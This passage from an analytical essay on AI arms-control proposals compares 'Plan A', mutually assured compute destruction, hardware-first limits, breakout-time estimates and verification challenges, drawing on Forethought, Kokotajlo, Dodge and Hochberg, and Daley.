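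The 50% estimate is a judgement, but it does not look too pessimistic given the historical record. Two of the four nuclear agreements with strong detection compared earlier, North Korea's freeze and the Iran deal, ended within ten years. Gan's main example is even more pessimistic, with a pause that stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Alexander cites the ends of New START and the Iran deal as reasons to finish the safety work within a decade or two, before the AI agreement collapses. Kokotajlo said he might prefer a complete halt if he became convinced that agreements could last for decades.

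### If the agreement breaks down

Forethought, a research group, used Plan A's assumptions to calculate how much faster AI could develop if the agreement collapsed and its growing stock of chips went into a race. Under those assumptions, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and the start of 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI's rapid self-improvement about five times faster. Compute grows tenfold twice by the start of 2033, which would make self-improvement about 25 times faster (5 × 5). By 2040 it has grown tenfold four times, which gives 625, and Forethought rounds this to 600.

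| Year of the breakdown | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of development compared with 2030 | Time to do what would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | About a day |

The figure for 2040 assumes that the fivefold gain repeats four times in a row, and nobody has data on such a run. Some experiments may take a minimum amount of time however many chips are available. In Kokotajlo's own, milder example, a year of development in 2029 shrinks to perhaps a month by 2033. A month would still be far less than the year the Iran deal was meant to provide.

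Better algorithms could shorten breakout time further. Companies would publish new methods, and the parties would then decide which were too dangerous to use, so a defector could start using the forbidden ones almost immediately. Forethought adds that as chips spread, more companies and countries would be able to break out. Each would have a reason to go first if it feared that another was about to.

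### Destroying chips as a deterrent

Plan A proposes to address this problem through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement broke down, neither country could defend these data centres. The neighbouring rival could seize them, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips first to stop the rival from using them. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them codes. Each country would keep a smaller reserve in proportion to what it had before the agreement, so a breakdown would return both to roughly the old balance.

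Destroying the chips would lengthen breakout time again just when the parties needed it. The scheme uses remote sites because a missile attack on data centres outside Washington could start a world war. Kokotajlo says other countries could host the sites if Canada or Mongolia refused. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) describes the scheme as a version of mutual assured AI malfunction, an earlier idea in which rival powers threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI.

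Forethought doubts that anyone could act fast enough. If development could be finished within days, taking a few days to notice the breach or destroy the chips might be too slow. A third major power would complicate enforcement further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would be within China's reach and others within America's, so the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of them.

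Forethought's greatest worry is whether a government would actually enforce the agreement. Fear of retaliation deters a country from launching a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would discourage a country from enforcing the agreement. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy American data centres and lose its own, or it could keep its data centres and join the race. Later in the plan, chip factories and robots would also be in places the rival could destroy, so enforcement would wipe out most of the physical economy of both countries, which looks like a much larger loss than Ikle's "double sacrifice". Enforcement would also leave China weaker relative to the United States. By 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both were reduced to their reserves.

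A government would also need to be sure that the danger was real. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the plan, notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of dangerous AI would be the opinion of experts who often disagree. It objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying chips. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job, and American regulators want the work banned. The two presidents threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critique argues that neither country is likely to accept terms that put its economy at a rival's mercy, because the rival might destroy the chips for an unrelated reason. One of Plan A's authors replied that even this loosely structured bargaining would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

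Kokotajlo says destroying data centres is ruinous by design. If it weren't, governments would do it over tariffs. Because it is, they would do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining complete dominance, and would handle lesser disputes through diplomacy. He accepts that a new American president might still press ahead with superintelligence, relying on safety research that looked sound but wasn't, and that other countries might not dare to stop it. He still thinks the world would be safer than it is now, because people would have had several years to study the problem in the open.

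That may be right, but the threat of destruction would then be credible only when the danger is obvious. A violator that began with an ambiguous step might provoke no response until it was too late. Forethought suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but one false alarm could destroy much of the world economy.

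### Limiting hardware first

Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, in which countries stop building data centres and chip factories and improve AI slowly through better software. If that agreement broke down, a defector would need a long time to make more chips and build data centres for them, whereas in Plan A the chips would already be installed.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be happy with it. But he prefers his own plan because progress in algorithms is hard to undo, and because new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to break existing safety methods. Better software would also help covert projects more than extra chips would, since ideas are harder to contain. Both plans shorten breakout time as long as the parties comply.

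In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on compute supply would often be enough to gain 15 to 30 years. Another objected that limits on data centres would not help if researchers found an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This problem is more serious for a plan that lets software improve than for one that tries to hold it back, though under Plan A any such algorithm would be published.

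Forethought's best argument for starting with hardware limits is that governments could reverse them later. If software progress proved too dangerous, they could allow more data centres. If they started with Plan A and then found they couldn't verify it or destroy chips quickly enough, they would have to persuade companies to give up enormously valuable equipment.

| Proposal | Chips | Permitted AI | Breakout time |
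|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Monitored, with at most 16 H100-equivalents together elsewhere | Existing models, but no new large training runs | May be short, so detection and enforcement must make up for it |
| September 2026 proposal | Limited, with further cuts if needed | Well below the danger level, with some models deleted | At least two to three years, by design |
| Plan A | Growing under inspection | Improves slowly, mostly through more compute | Shrinks, unless the parties destroy the new chips |
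| Forethought's alternative | No new data centres or factories | Improves slowly through better software | Shrinks as software improves |

### Would governments want any of these agreements?

Military value explained the historical cases better than breakout time did, and AI promises more military and economic value than almost anything states have tried to ban. Plan A tries to make an agreement attractive by letting countries keep most of AI's economic benefits, but estimates only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it.

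China may not think it needs an agreement. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts China about eight months behind the United States in AI but ahead in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. One of the plan's authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But both governments have to want a deal at the same time, and a country that expects to win has little reason to stop.

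*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that the United States should not even try to reach an agreement, because China would sign it, break it in secret and benefit while American courts made American companies comply. The paper cites Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance. Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any visible change in a country's stock of AI. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips, tools and expertise to China and its allies.

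The example of the legal brief shows how hard it would be to police the use of AI. It is a weaker argument against limiting training, which takes thousands of chips in places inspectors can find. Expecting cheating is also a reason to have inspections, and Plan A assumes that both sides will cheat if they can. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling the same supply chain, and they admit that current controls leak. They report estimates that America's advantage there will last five to ten years. If those are right, export controls would delay China for a limited time, as a treaty might, but would not restrain the United States.

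Inspections could also reveal military and commercial secrets. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below the limit might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, which sites do military work, and how a leading company trains its models. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better monitoring can increase this risk, because software that is good at finding violations is also good at extracting secrets from the same data. Governments would then restrict access. Opponents of the agreement would point to the resulting uncertainty and demand more inspections, which would increase the fear of spying.

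*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's monitoring equipment would give governments the technical means to read almost everything people do with AI. Under the plan, only a tiny fraction of the world's chips would fully protect users from having their queries stored.

How much uncertainty to accept would be a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

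Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors follow it. Neither country would have to limit what it built. Monitors would have to find an undeclared run before it finished, because a warning would come too late once the model had been trained and copied. The size of training runs would also become a less useful guide as methods improved and developers got more out of models by using more compute after training.

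Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A leading country that expected a lasting monopoly would rather keep its work secret. Mutual warning would shorten detection time without changing breakout time. A government that received a warning might simply speed up its own programme, but warnings could also prevent a race caused by one government's false belief that the other had already started.
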